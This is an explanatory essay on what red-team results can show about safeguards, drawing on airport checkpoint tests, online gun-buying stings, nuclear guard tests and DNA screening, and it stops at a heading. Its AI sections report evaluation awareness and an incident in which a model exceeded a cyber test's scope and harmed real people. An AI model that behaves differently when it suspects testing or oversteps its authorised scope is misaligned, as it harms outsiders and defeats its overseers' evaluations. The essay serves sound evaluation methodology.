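# When a Red-Team Exercise Is Valid Evidence About a Safeguard

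## What a red-team exercise is and which claims it can support

A red-team exercise is a test in which authorised people play the adversary and try to get past a safeguard. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a harmful act, such as a checkpoint, a system that screens orders for dangerous goods, or a filter on an AI model. The testers count how many of their attempts succeed and report the count to whoever runs or regulates the safeguard. Armies, airports, computer-security firms and AI developers run such exercises. People draw different conclusions from the same count, and most of those conclusions need further evidence.

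The term "red team" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussians and red ones for the enemy. The RAND Corporation used the same colours in simulations it ran for the US government during the Cold War, with red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency set up red teams to look for weaknesses in classified computer systems, and AI companies later borrowed the term from computer security. NIST, the US standards institute, still defines a red team in its glossary as people "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities".

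A covert test is a red-team exercise in which the staff or system being tested does not know when the test will happen or what it will involve, but someone in charge does. At US airports, programme managers notify the airport's security director and the local police before testing starts, according to *Aviation Security* (2019), a review by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress.

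An exercise can test one component or a whole screening regime, meaning all the rules, people and tools that decide who or what gets through. An end-to-end test covers the whole regime in normal operation. Majumdar and colleagues criticize AI red teams for mostly testing the model alone and neglecting the product, users and procedures around it. A result for one component does not carry over to the whole regime, because other safeguards may catch what a weak filter misses, and attackers may find a way around a strong one.

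### Why institutions test covertly

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 18/2010* (2010) distinguishes three ways to check whether aviation safeguards work. A security audit is an in-depth examination of whether an airport or company implements its security measures fully and all the time. An inspection is narrower and checks whether staff carry out a set of linked measures effectively and to the required standard. In a test, the authority simulates an attempt at an unlawful act to see how well the measures work.

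Auditors may announce themselves and send a questionnaire ahead, while inspectors normally arrive without warning. Both rely on documents, observation, interviews and checks that measures are in place. They can establish that the scanner is on, the officer has had the training and the written procedure is current. A test is the most direct way to find out whether a prohibited item would still get past that officer.

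Secrecy matters because people work differently when they expect a test. GAO reports that US airport screeners did worse when a contractor repeated tests that airport staff had been running locally, and that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency in charge, attributed the better local results partly to some tests not having been kept secret. AI models pose a similar problem. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

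Keeping a test secret is hard in a small community. European regulators discussed this problem in February 2026, and the European Civil Aviation Conference reported that some places have few testers, who are known to the people they test (ECAC 2026). To address this problem, the European Commission's draft *Annex to the Commission Regulation amending Regulation (EC) No 300/2008* (2025) added the "overt test", an announced exercise for cases where authorities cannot carry out enough ordinary tests or where local conditions would spoil them. The Commission adopted the amending rules as *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/247* (2026). The International Civil Aviation Organization's definition of a security test, which Brazil's aviation regulator, ANAC, reprints in its glossary entry *security test*, also covers any "covert or overt trial". An announced exercise is good evidence of what staff can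 do when they are ready, but weaker evidence of what they do on an ordinary shift.

Covert tests still need to be supplemented by other checks. Testers try a handful of routes, whereas an audit can cover every measure at an airport. A miss also does not by itself show whether training, procedure or equipment was at fault. European authorities must use audits, inspections and tests together.

### Five terms

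- A *miss* is a test item that the safeguard should have stopped and did not. The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of attempts. A smoke alarm that stays silent during a fire has missed.
- A *false alarm* is a harmless person, order or request that the safeguard flags or blocks, as when the smoke alarm goes off over burnt toast.
- The *base rate* is the share of real cases, outside the test, that are in fact malicious. If 2 in every 1,000 people who walk into a shop intend to steal, the base rate is 0.2 percent.
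- A *threat model* is a statement of which adversary the safeguard must stop, with that adversary's skill, knowledge, money and time. A fence against the neighbour's dog has a different threat model from a fence against burglars.
- The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable a result is if the safeguard is weak than if it is sound. In the same way, if a wet umbrella in the hall is twenty times as probable on a rainy day as on a dry one, its likelihood ratio as evidence of rain is 20.

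A likelihood ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. A ratio below 1 means the result is evidence that the safeguard is sound.

### The five claims

"Testers got through in four of ten attempts" is a description of ten attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, separate descriptions like this from inferential claims, which extend a result to cases outside the test, and from evaluative claims, which add a judgement such as "superior". They write about AI red teaming, but the distinction holds for a checkpoint just as well. Most of what people conclude from a red-team result goes beyond description, and amounts to one of these:

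1. A way through exists.
2. The safeguard misses a given share of attempts.
3. The safeguard is good enough.
4. One safeguard is better than another.
5. People are at greater risk.

### Evidence that a way through exists

One genuine success is enough to show that a safeguard can fail. The testers have to show that the safeguard should have stopped the item and that the item got through, and they should be able to reproduce the result. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a formula for the strength of a reproduced success. If the testing procedure yields a false success with probability ε, the likelihood ratio in favor of the failure being possible is 1/ε. When ε is 0.01, the ratio is 100. The formula assumes that the testers would certainly find a real weakness. If they would find it only half the time, the ratio drops to 50, which is still strong evidence.

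Failed attempts cannot prove that no way through exists. Testers would have to try every route with every level of skill and under all conditions, and no number of attempts would cover all of that. The eleventh tester may think of something the first ten did not. When successes are rare, a clean record is nearly as probable if a way through exists as if none does, so Kaur puts its likelihood ratio on this question at about 1, however long the record. A null result (an exercise in which no tester got through) can still put an upper limit on how often a given kind of tester succeeds. For example, ten failures in ten attempts would be unlikely for a tester who normally gets through half the time.

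This asymmetry applies only to whether a vulnerability exists, not to how often it produces harm. In one of Kaur's cases, an AI model gives a harmful answer to either 1 percent or 0.5 percent of test prompts. In a test of 520 prompts, one would expect about five harmful answers at the higher rate. A single harmful answer would prove that the model can produce one, but it would also be evidence for the lower rate, because getting exactly one is about seven times as probable at that rate as at the higher one.

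### Evidence for a miss rate

A miss rate is mostly a claim about attempts that the test didn't include, so the tested attempts have to represent them. GAO cites the statistical rule that generalising from a sample requires a selection process that includes randomness. The European Commission asks auditors and inspectors for a "representative sample", large and varied enough to support general conclusions.

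Testers who are looking for a weakness choose the attempts they expect to succeed. US airport tests have long been used both to find vulnerabilities and to measure performance. GAO's *Transportation Security* (2008) lists both purposes, while the TSA's page *Covert Testing* stresses the search for weaknesses in training, procedures or technology and says the point is not to catch officers out. Both aims are sensible, but if testers chose their attempts because those looked likely to work, their success rate will usually overstate how often ordinary attempts succeed.

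A miss rate also depends on the threat model. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the observed success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which is defined only once someone specifies what counts as success, which goals the adversary pursues, and what resources and information the adversary has. If the testers get another week, the true rate may change even though the safeguard has not. A claim such as "the gate misses 40 percent" is therefore incomplete unless it states who was attacking and what they were trying to do.

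The attempts must also be independent. An adaptive tester changes approach based on how the safeguard responds, so each attempt depends on the one before. Kaur counts such a tester's whole campaign as a single trial, even if it contains a hundred attempts. Similarly, reproducing one success adds little to an estimate of the miss rate, because repeating an attempt that has already worked samples nothing new.

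### Evidence that a safeguard is good enough

Judging whether a safeguard is good enough requires a standard, which should be set before the test. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, sets out the steps in order. Developers first state what the safeguard must prevent, preferably specifying the threat actors and assumptions they are considering. They then describe their safeguards, gather evidence that these are sufficient, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether the evidence and plan together justify the claim. Red-team results are one of several kinds of evidence. The Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* then gives an example of a safety case, a reasoned argument that a system is safe enough to deploy.

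The standard contains a value judgement that testers cannot supply, about how much worse it is to approve a weak safeguard than to delay a sound one. Kaur shows that the evidence a judge should demand depends on this judgement and on how likely the safeguard seemed to be weak beforehand. A regulator who considers wrongful approval a hundred times worse than needless delay, and who initially thinks the safeguard is as likely to be weak as sound, needs a result at least a hundred times as probable from a sound safeguard as from a weak one.

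A red team's failure to break a safeguard is evidence for the safeguard only if the team could have broken a weak one. The testers can check this by trying their methods on a positive control, a target already known to be weak. If they fail there too, their failure against the real safeguard is very weak evidence that it works. The standard for passing should also limit false alarms, because a safeguard that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero.

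### Evidence that one safeguard is better than another

Two success rates may measure different things even if they look comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a valid comparison. It must make sense to compare the quantities behind the rates, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. For example, comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with the old drug's three-year rate would not be a sound way to judge the new drug.

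Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined such a comparison by Huang and colleagues, in which one method of attacking an AI model succeeded on 89 percent of goals and another on 31 percent. The higher score counted the best of 392 responses per goal, while the lower score was based on one response per goal. If a single try has a 1 percent chance of success, 392 tries have a 98 percent chance of at least one success. The gap may therefore reflect the number of tries more than the quality of the method. Comparing two safeguards presents the same problem when they face different numbers of tries.

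Scoring can also create a difference where none exists. In an example from the same paper, two AI systems each fail half the time, and an automatic scorer correctly classifies about 80 percent of each system's outputs. The measured failure rates are 60 and 46 percent because the scorer makes different errors on each system. It flags 90 percent of the first system's real failures and wrongly flags 30 percent of its harmless outputs as failures, compared with 76 and 16 percent for the second. A fair comparison needs the same threat model, the same number of tries, the same definition of failure, and a separate check of the scorer's errors on each safeguard.

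### Evidence that people are at greater risk

The US Department of Homeland Security, whose definition GAO uses, calculates risk from threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat is how likely an adversary is to attempt an attack, judged from intent and capability. Vulnerability is how likely the attempt is to succeed, and consequence is the harm that follows. A red-team exercise provides evidence about vulnerability, which doesn't determine risk by itself, since even a gate that misses 40 percent of intruders does no harm if no intruders come.

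A claim about risk therefore needs the base rate of malicious attempts and an estimate of the damage. A claim that risk is greater also needs a baseline, such as last year's risk or the risk without the new technology. The test cases also have to resemble real ones. Kaur points out that without reason to think they do, even zero failures in a test places no upper limit on failures in use.

### A warehouse gate tested ten times

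Suppose a warehouse has one staffed gate, and nobody may enter without a valid pass. The insurer will accept a gate that lets in at most 5 percent of opportunistic outsiders, meaning people with no inside help and no special equipment. The owner finds ten testers who fit that description and sends each once, on ten randomly chosen shifts, without telling the guards. A tester who reaches the loading bay counts as a miss.

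The table gives four possible results. The limits on the miss rate hold at 95 percent confidence.

| Misses in ten | Does a way through exist? | Miss rate for such outsiders | Does the gate meet the 5 percent standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unknown | Below about 26 percent | Not shown |
| 1 | Yes, if the miss is genuine | Below about 39 percent | Not shown either way |
| 4 | Yes | Above about 15 percent | No |
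| 10 | Yes | Above about 74 percent | No |

One miss in ten attempts shows that outsiders can get in, especially if a tester can repeat it. But it is of almost no use to the insurer, because it barely distinguishes a gate that misses 20 percent of outsiders from one that misses 5 percent. The first would produce exactly one miss about 27 percent of the time and the second about 32 percent of the time, a likelihood ratio of roughly 0.85. Four misses would favour the 20 percent gate by a factor of about 90. No misses would favour the 5 percent gate by a factor of between five and six, but no result from only ten attempts could show that the gate meets the standard.

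Comparing this gate with another requires a second test. Suppose the owner runs the same exercise at a different warehouse, and the first gate misses one tester while the second misses four. If both gates were equally likely to miss a tester, chance alone would split the five misses at least this unevenly about three times in ten. The owner therefore has reason to test further but can't yet say which gate is better.

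None of the four results, not even ten misses, shows that the stock is at greater risk, because the owner would also need to know how often outsiders try to get in, what they would take, and what the situation was before.

The design of the exercise matters as much as the number of attempts. If one tester had made all ten attempts in a single night, learning from each, they would count as one campaign, and the owner couldn't use them to estimate a miss rate. If a guard had heard about the exercise, catching every attempt would only show how the guards perform when they are on alert. If the testers had been retired security officers, the result would apply to a different threat model from the insurer's.

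### Questions for a judge

Someone deciding what a red-team result shows can take the questions in this order, because a good answer to a later question usually cannot make up for a flaw found in an earlier one. For example, if the exercise used the wrong testers, running more trials only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

1. Which of the five claims is the result supposed to support? A press release may report one success and conclude that the public is in danger.
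2. Who did the testing, and what did each side know? The testers' skill and inside knowledge should match the threat model, and the judge needs to know whether the staff expected them.
3. What counted as a failure? A definition can be exact and still useless. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a study that scores an AI model as unsafe whenever its answer contains the word "hibiscus".
4. How many independent trials were there, and what does the count support? The unit may be a person, an order, a prompt or a whole campaign.
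5. How common are malicious attempts outside the test? Without a base rate, nobody can turn a miss rate into an expected number of harmful acts, or tell how many of the safeguard's alarms are false.
6. What does the published report include, and what does it leave out? Chouldechova and colleagues found that AI red-teaming papers often define their success rates ambiguously and omit the calculation from the code they release, so that readers cannot tell whether two rates are comparable.

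## Who does the testing, and what each side knows

The miss rate is misleading when the testers do not match the adversary in the threat model. A safeguard looks weaker than it is if the testers are more skilled or better informed than the real adversary, and stronger than it is if they are less capable.

An exercise can greatly misestimate how often a safeguard fails if its testers are more or less trained than real intruders. Suppose a gate stops 90 percent of untrained intruders but only 30 percent of trained ones, and 95 percent of real intruders are untrained. The gate then misses 13 percent of real intruders. An exercise using only trained testers would give a miss rate of about 70 percent, and one using only untrained testers would give about 10 percent.

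When testers differ in ability from the real attackers, the result can still be useful if we know which group is stronger. If amateurs get through, professionals probably can too, and if professionals keep failing, amateurs probably would as well. But we can infer little about amateurs from a professional's success, or about professionals from an amateur's failure. This reasoning assumes that the stronger party can do whatever the weaker one can, which is usually but not always true. For example, a guard may wave through a harmless-looking amateur but stop someone who seems too well prepared.

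### The airport checkpoint tests of 2015

On 1 June 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had got mock explosives or banned weapons through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) attributed the figure to officials briefed on the findings of the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, the department's internal watchdog. The same day, the department's secretary, Jeh Johnson, announced that the acting head of the TSA would move to another post.

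Eight days after the leak, the inspector general, John Roth, testified in the Senate that his office had recently completed the fieldwork (Roth 2015, *Oversight of the Transportation Security Administration*). The tests examined software that flags possible threats on body scans, and how well screeners identified and resolved those threats. He said the results were classified as Secret and that he could discuss them only in general terms. The final report was due in late summer or early autumn, so ABC's sources must have been describing preliminary results. The public figure of 67 in 70 comes from what those unnamed officials told ABC.

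Roth's office completed the classified report in September and gave copies to the department and to the House oversight committee. Roth called the results "disappointing and troubling" in *TSA* (2015), his public testimony to that committee on 3 November. His office had run multiple tests at eight airports of different sizes, including some with private screeners, and the results were consistent across all eight. The tests covered the checkpoint as a whole, and the failures involved technology, procedures and human error.

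ABC and Roth described the testers differently. ABC said "Homeland Security Red Teams" carried out the tests at "dozens" of airports, and also mentioned a 2013 failure to catch a red-team tester. That year John Pistole, then head of the TSA, described the agency's red team to Congress as "super terrorists" who "know exactly what our protocols are" and could prepare items that even the best terrorists could not. Readers of the article could easily conclude that these specialists achieved the 67 successes.

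Roth told the House committee that the testers were auditors from his Office of Audits, "without any special knowledge or training". ABC therefore appears to have mistaken the inspector general's auditors for the TSA's in-house specialists. Both groups are red teams in the broad sense, which may explain the confusion. The security writer Bruce Schneier quoted ABC's description the next day (Schneier (2015), in *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints*).

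The mix-up changes what the result shows. If specialists with inside knowledge had beaten the checkpoints 67 times, the TSA could have answered that hardly any real attacker has their abilities. It can't give that answer if the testers were ordinary auditors. Even with the margin of error in 70 tests, the checkpoints missed the great majority of attempts by people with no special training.

Schneier's argument also depends on who the testers were. He had long held that screeners don't need to catch every weapon, because a decent chance of being caught is enough to make a plot unattractive. He wrote that a 95 percent failure rate was bad because a plotter could count on success. But a plotter can count on success only if he can do about as well as the testers did, which is a reasonable assumption if they were untrained auditors but doubtful if they were "super terrorists".

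Roth's description leaves open whether the tests drew on inside knowledge. He also told the committee that the review was possible only because his office and auditors had "unfettered access" to the information they needed, and his office had carried out eight covert audits of passenger and baggage screening since 2004. If experienced colleagues used that information to choose the test items, the exercise drew on inside knowledge even though the people walking through the checkpoint had no special training. Anyone judging the exercise would need to know who designed the tests as well as who carried them out.

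Officials who saw the findings took them seriously. Johnson called in the TSA's leadership within 24 hours of receiving the preliminary results, according to Roth. The agency's new administrator, Neffenger, told senators his highest priority was to find and fix the root causes. Their response makes it hard to dismiss the tests as unfair, though it doesn't confirm the exact count.

### Two attempts to buy firearms online

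Testers can also differ from the real adversary in how they present themselves, as two investigations of online gun sales in the US show. Federal law requires licensed dealers to run a background check on a buyer, but private sellers generally do not have to. A private seller must still refuse anyone he knows or has reason to believe is legally barred from having a gun, such as a convicted felon. The safeguard in both investigations was the seller's willingness to refuse.

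In 2011, New York City hired 15 private investigators to contact 125 private gun sellers in 14 states. The City of New York's *Point, Click, Fire* (2011) reports that the investigators included retired police officers and prosecutors, and that everyone who ran the tests had completed training designed by the investigations firm Kroll. They told each seller that they "probably couldn't pass a background check", and 77 sellers (62 percent) still agreed to sell. The investigators then arranged to meet five of the 77 and completed all five purchases.

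GAO got the opposite result a few years later in *Internet Firearm Sales* (2017). Its agents tried 72 times to buy a gun from private sellers on ordinary websites and never received one. The seller refused in 56 attempts, the website froze the agents' account in five, and the seller appeared to be running a scam in the remaining 11. Twice the agents paid and received nothing.

| | New York City, 2011 | GAO, 2015–2017 |
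|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 125 sellers | 72 attempts |
| What the buyer disclosed | Probably could not pass a check | A specific legal bar, stated outright |
| What counted as a successful purchase attempt | The seller agreed to sell | The agents received a gun |
| Successes | 77 (62 percent) | 0 |

The gap is too large to be due to chance. The different definitions of success explain some of it, but probably not much. Even if all 11 apparent scammers had agreed to sell, and GAO had counted them as the city would have, GAO's rate would have been 15 percent.

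How the buyers presented themselves is a more plausible explanation. GAO's agents followed one of five scenarios, each based on a category of people whom federal law bars from having guns, and told the seller why they belonged to that category. A seller who went ahead could hardly claim ignorance. The city's buyers gave a vaguer warning, which a seller could more easily take as a joke or ignore. The GAO agents' statements may also have made sellers suspect a sting, because police informants use the same approach. GAO notes this, citing court cases.

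Delivery mattered too. The city's investigators confirmed that the seller would meet in person, whereas 29 of GAO's 56 refusals came from sellers who said they would not ship a firearm. Some of those sellers might have refused any distant buyer, even one without a criminal record.

The two investigations also chose sellers differently. The city looked for websites with few identity rules, and favoured sellers who posted many advertisements, offered models common in crime or listed their contact details. GAO picked recent advertisements within a price range, from websites chosen partly for their size and variety. Neither sample was random. GAO calls its results illustrative and says they cannot be generalised. The city's 62 percent likewise describes only the sellers it targeted, and is probably higher than the rate among private sellers in general.

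The NRA-ILA's *You've Got Fail* (2018), from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, presented GAO's zero as an embarrassment for supporters of gun control. The zero is decent evidence that sellers refuse buyers who announce that they are barred, which is what GAO set out to test. But a real buyer with a criminal record has no reason to announce it, and a private seller has no duty to ask. GAO's result on ordinary websites is therefore almost no evidence about whether such buyers can get guns there. The city's buyers were somewhat closer to the real adversary, but they also disclosed more than a careful criminal would.

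GAO had its buyers say nothing only on a dark-web marketplace, a hidden site that requires special software, where two of seven attempts succeeded. Because both the market and the buyers' behaviour differed, the comparison can't show how much their silence mattered. To measure that, an investigator would have to send silent, vague and explicit buyers to similar sellers on the same websites.

### Defenders who expect the test

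In June 2003 the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee, which makes and stores nuclear weapons components, tested its guards against four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two, but they won all four, which made the site manager suspicious.

The Energy Department's inspector general then investigated. The resulting report, *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), found that two participating guards had seen the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected what they did or what they told others, but the inspectors still judged the results "tainted" and advised against relying on them. The inspectors were also told that word of the next targets had spread among the guards after the first attack.

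The guards may have been better than the simulations predicted. The exercise was supposed to provide realistic data on that question, but the leak made this impossible and so damaged the evidence about both the guards and the simulations.

Warning a guard force about a test attack can make its wins much weaker evidence of its strength. Suppose a strong force wins 90 percent of unannounced attacks, a weak one wins 50 percent, and the attacks are independent. Four wins in a row are then about ten times as probable from the strong force as from the weak one. If a warning raises the chances of winning each attack to 95 and 85 percent, four wins are only about 1.6 times as probable from the strong force, which is hardly any evidence.

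An announced test can still reveal a serious problem. If the defenders lose despite the warning, that is strong evidence of weakness, because they wouldn't normally have that advantage.

The leak at Y-12 may not have been an isolated case. The inspectors interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors across the Oak Ridge complex, which includes Y-12. Several described a pattern going back to the mid-1980s, in which guards learned the target of an attack in advance or managers swapped in their best-prepared people. The inspectors considered these accounts credible but had no documents to confirm or refute them. Two employees of the guard contractor, Wackenhut, denied the allegations against them. They said training focused on the site's greatest vulnerabilities, which were also the focus of the tests, so colleagues could have mistaken ordinary preparation for a leak.

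That explanation is possible, and a related problem exists even when nobody cheats. If guards train mainly for the scenarios testers use, their results will overstate how well they would handle a different attack. Testers can reduce this problem by including some scenarios the guards have not practised.

Y-12 had another leak in 2012, this time of a written test of the guards' knowledge. *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (Friedman, 2012) reports that the department had begun a comprehensive inspection after a security breach that July. *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*, an article on the inspector general's findings, describes how the test reached the guards. The government emailed it to the site's main contractor, which forwarded it to a manager at the guard company. It then passed to shift captains and their subordinates, who treated it as a "training aid",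 though its heading identified it as the test key. The employees said they had not intended to cheat. The inspector general found this claim questionable but could not disprove it.

This happened without a break-in because the test passed along the normal chain of management. The inspector general recommended clearer rules on when to use "trusted agents", insiders who know about a test and keep it from those being tested, according to the local news site Oak Ridge Today. Anyone judging the test should ask who the trusted agents were, when they learned of it and whether they also supervised the people taking it.

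### AI models that suspect a test

An AI model can suspect a test even if nobody has leaked anything, because the task may look artificial. The forum contributor cheema (2026) defines evaluation awareness as a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The model may mention that it recognises the test in its output or reasoning, or the recognition may be visible only in its internal activity.

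Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

According to cheema, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to review transcripts of its automated behavioural audits of the same model. In 43 percent of the transcripts, the readings linked the model's treatment of the situation as a test to a concrete choice it made. The figures for three earlier Anthropic models were between 32 and 36 percent. AISI's figure is compatible with Anthropic's because it covers any consideration that the situation might be a test.

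Neither figure shows how much, or in which direction, suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour. A model may suspect a test in nearly every case and behave exactly as it would otherwise, or rarely suspect one but change its behaviour completely when it does. Cheema objects that Anthropic published little or no estimate of this effect for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists a related limitation, that evaluation awareness may be more common in its models than the company believes.

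It is fairly safe to assume that a warning improves guards' performance, but it could make an AI model behave better or worse. The model may behave better because the situation looks like one that will be graded, or worse because it looks like one where nobody can get hurt.

An incident during AISI's own testing in July 2026 raised the second possibility. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

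AISI researchers then studied the model's behaviour in simulated versions of the same test (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They found that it often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so a mistaken belief about the test doesn't fully explain the harmful actions. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

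Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better in this investigation, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason was improved training or awareness of being evaluated. Either would produce the same good scores, so testers can't tell from the scores which explanation is right. They could instead give a model two versions of the same task, one of which looks more like a test. If the model behaves differently in the two versions, results from the more test-like one are a poor guide to ordinary use.

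This problem arises when the safeguard is the model's own behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request. A separate filter that applies fixed rules to each message works the same way in a test as in ordinary use. A judge should therefore find out which part of an AI system stopped the testers before deciding how much the model's suspicions matter.

### Independence and interests

Wackenhut, the guard contractor at Y-12, helped to plan in detail the tests that its own guards took, and it earned fees that depended on its performance. The inspector general asked the department to reconsider whether one contractor should both plan the tests and guard the site, and to separate the planners from the guards more strictly. This arrangement casts doubt on good results even if everyone is honest, because an outsider cannot tell whether the guards did well because the defence was strong or because the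 test was easy.

Other testers have an interest in finding failures. New York City's investigation appeared in a report that called for a background check on every gun sale, and a high failure rate supported that proposal. The city's choice of targets also favoured a high rate. But the report explains how the investigators selected sellers and gives results by state and for the main websites. The investigators also recorded their contacts with sellers. Readers can therefore discount the headline rate and still accept the 77 agreements to sell.

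A tester's preference for one result is a reason to look harder at choices that could have favoured it. The preference matters less when the result goes the other way. GAO carried out its gun-buying tests at the request of three members of Congress, whom the NRA-ILA describes as "staunchly anti-gun". If that description is right, the requesters had little to gain from a count of zero, so few readers would suspect GAO of arranging it for them.

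Independence also requires access to information. Roth complained in November 2015 that a Justice Department memorandum would let audited agencies decide which records their inspectors general could see, which he called an "inherent conflict of interest". Roth had an interest of his own, since he was asking Congress to guarantee that access by law and used the airport tests to show the value of his office. His argument is still sound, because an agency that controls the evidence can hide its worst failures even from an honest tester.

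Outsiders may not know enough to design a realistic test, while insiders may have reasons to make it easy, or to make it hard if they want a bigger budget. One solution is to let insiders propose scenarios and have an independent body choose among them, recruit the testers and keep the records. Another is for two bodies with different interests to examine the same evidence, as Anthropic and AISI did after the July incident. According to XenoSpectrum, both concluded that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. Their agreement is stronger evidence than either finding alone, because Anthropic had no commercial reason to reach that conclusion.

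### Authorisation

A safeguard's owner can give permission for its own staff and property, but a test may also affect other people. The organisers need legal authority for the testers' actions, limits on those actions, and someone who can stop the exercise. In NBC New York's *NYC Investigators Make Illegal Online Gun Buys*, then-mayor Michael Bloomberg said the city's investigators had obeyed federal law and the city had sent its results to the federal firearms bureau. GAO referred its two dark-web purchases to law enforcement.

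Authorisation limits what a test can show, because a real adversary doesn't need permission. If the law or the rules of the exercise prevent testers from doing something that criminals would do, the measured miss rate may be too low. The organisers should publish the general limits on the testers so readers can judge how far they fell short of the threat model.

AISI faced this trade-off after the July incident. It had given the AI agents internet access to match an attacker's tools, and some agents used it against people who had not agreed to take part. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet controls, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. By October it could resume most of its work. The new controls protect outsiders, but if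 any of them remove tools a real attacker would have, the agents could look less capable than they are.

Secrecy creates a similar conflict. Everyone who has to approve a test or keep it safe could also reveal it. The organisers should tell as few people as safety and the law allow, and record who knew what and when. If a result looks suspiciously good, as at Y-12, investigators can trace who might have warned the defenders.

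### Separate groups at stated skill levels

Most disputes about testers arise because an exercise used only one kind of tester. Defenders can dismiss a successful attack by calling the testers unrealistically skilled, and critics can call them amateurs if the attack fails. Organisers can answer both objections by using several groups with different levels of skill and knowledge, and reporting each group's results separately.

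Suppose three groups of 20 testers try to get past a safeguard, and each tester gets one attempt. The table shows possible results for two safeguards.

| Testers | Misses by safeguard A | Misses by safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained outsiders | 2 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Trained outsiders | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Trained testers with inside knowledge | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| All testers | 24 of 60 | 24 of 60 |

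Both safeguards have an overall miss rate of 40 percent, but that figure hides their different problems. Safeguard A stops most untrained people but fails badly against insiders, so its owner should worry about who knows its procedures. Safeguard B does equally badly against everyone, which suggests a more basic fault, such as inattentive staff or unreliable equipment. An owner who mainly fears opportunists should prefer A, and one who mainly fears a dishonest employee should prefer B.

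Labels for testers have to be specific, because "expert" could mean a retired police officer, a professional smuggler or someone who helped write the screening rules. For each group, the organisers should state the testers' relevant experience, how much time and money they could spend, and what inside information they and the test's designers had. The organisers should also state what the defenders knew.

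At the airports, the inspector general's auditors and the TSA's specialists could have tested the same checkpoints over the same period. If both groups had usually succeeded, it would hardly have mattered which team ABC meant. In the gun-buying tests, the groups would have disclosed different information to the seller, and at Y-12 some shifts could have been warned and others not.

Using several groups of testers costs more. The inspectors heard at Y-12 that each live test there cost between $50,000 and $85,000. Dividing a fixed number of tests among three groups also makes each group's miss rate less certain. An organiser with little money should give most attempts to the group closest to the threat model and a few to a stronger group, to look for weaknesses that ordinary testers would not find. The organiser should also assign the groups to shifts at random, because specialists who always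 go last may face guards already alerted by earlier attempts.

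## What counts as a failure in covert orders to DNA synthesis companies

Before testers can count misses, they have to settle what the safeguard should have stopped. This is clear at an airport checkpoint, because passengers may not carry explosives. It is less clear when the item is legal to sell and the seller has only promised to check orders carefully. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) covertly ordered DNA from 38 companies, and 36 shipped it. The researchers and the industry disagree about how many of the 36 shipments were failures.

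### Voluntary screening and a newspaper's purchase in 2006

DNA synthesis companies make DNA to a customer's specification, mostly for research. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, describes two checks that many of them carry out. Customer screening checks the person or institution placing the order, and sequence screening checks the order for "sequences of concern", the industry's term for DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. When software flags one, staff are supposed to ask the customer for evidence of a legitimate use and refuse the order if the answers don't satisfy them. No general US law requires these checks, and AEI cites an expert estimate that 20 percent of orders go unscreened.

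In June 2006 *The Guardian* reported that one of its journalists had bought a short piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London home. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that scientists had advised the reporter on how to keep the piece as harmless as possible. The piece was less than 0.05% of the virus's genome. Companies did not normally screen such orders then, because of the risk of false alarms. The purchase therefore exposed a gap in the rules, since companies had not undertaken to catch an order like this.

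*Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), by the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a US public-private partnership, says the purchase drew considerable attention to screening. Seven companies formed an industry group that summer, but it relied on volunteers and eventually lapsed. In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members follow a common protocol for screening orders and customers. The US government published voluntary guidance a year later. The article was not the only cause of these reforms. Epstein and colleagues note that some companies were already screening when it appeared, and that scientists and companies had discussed screening at a conference the month before.

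### The MIT test

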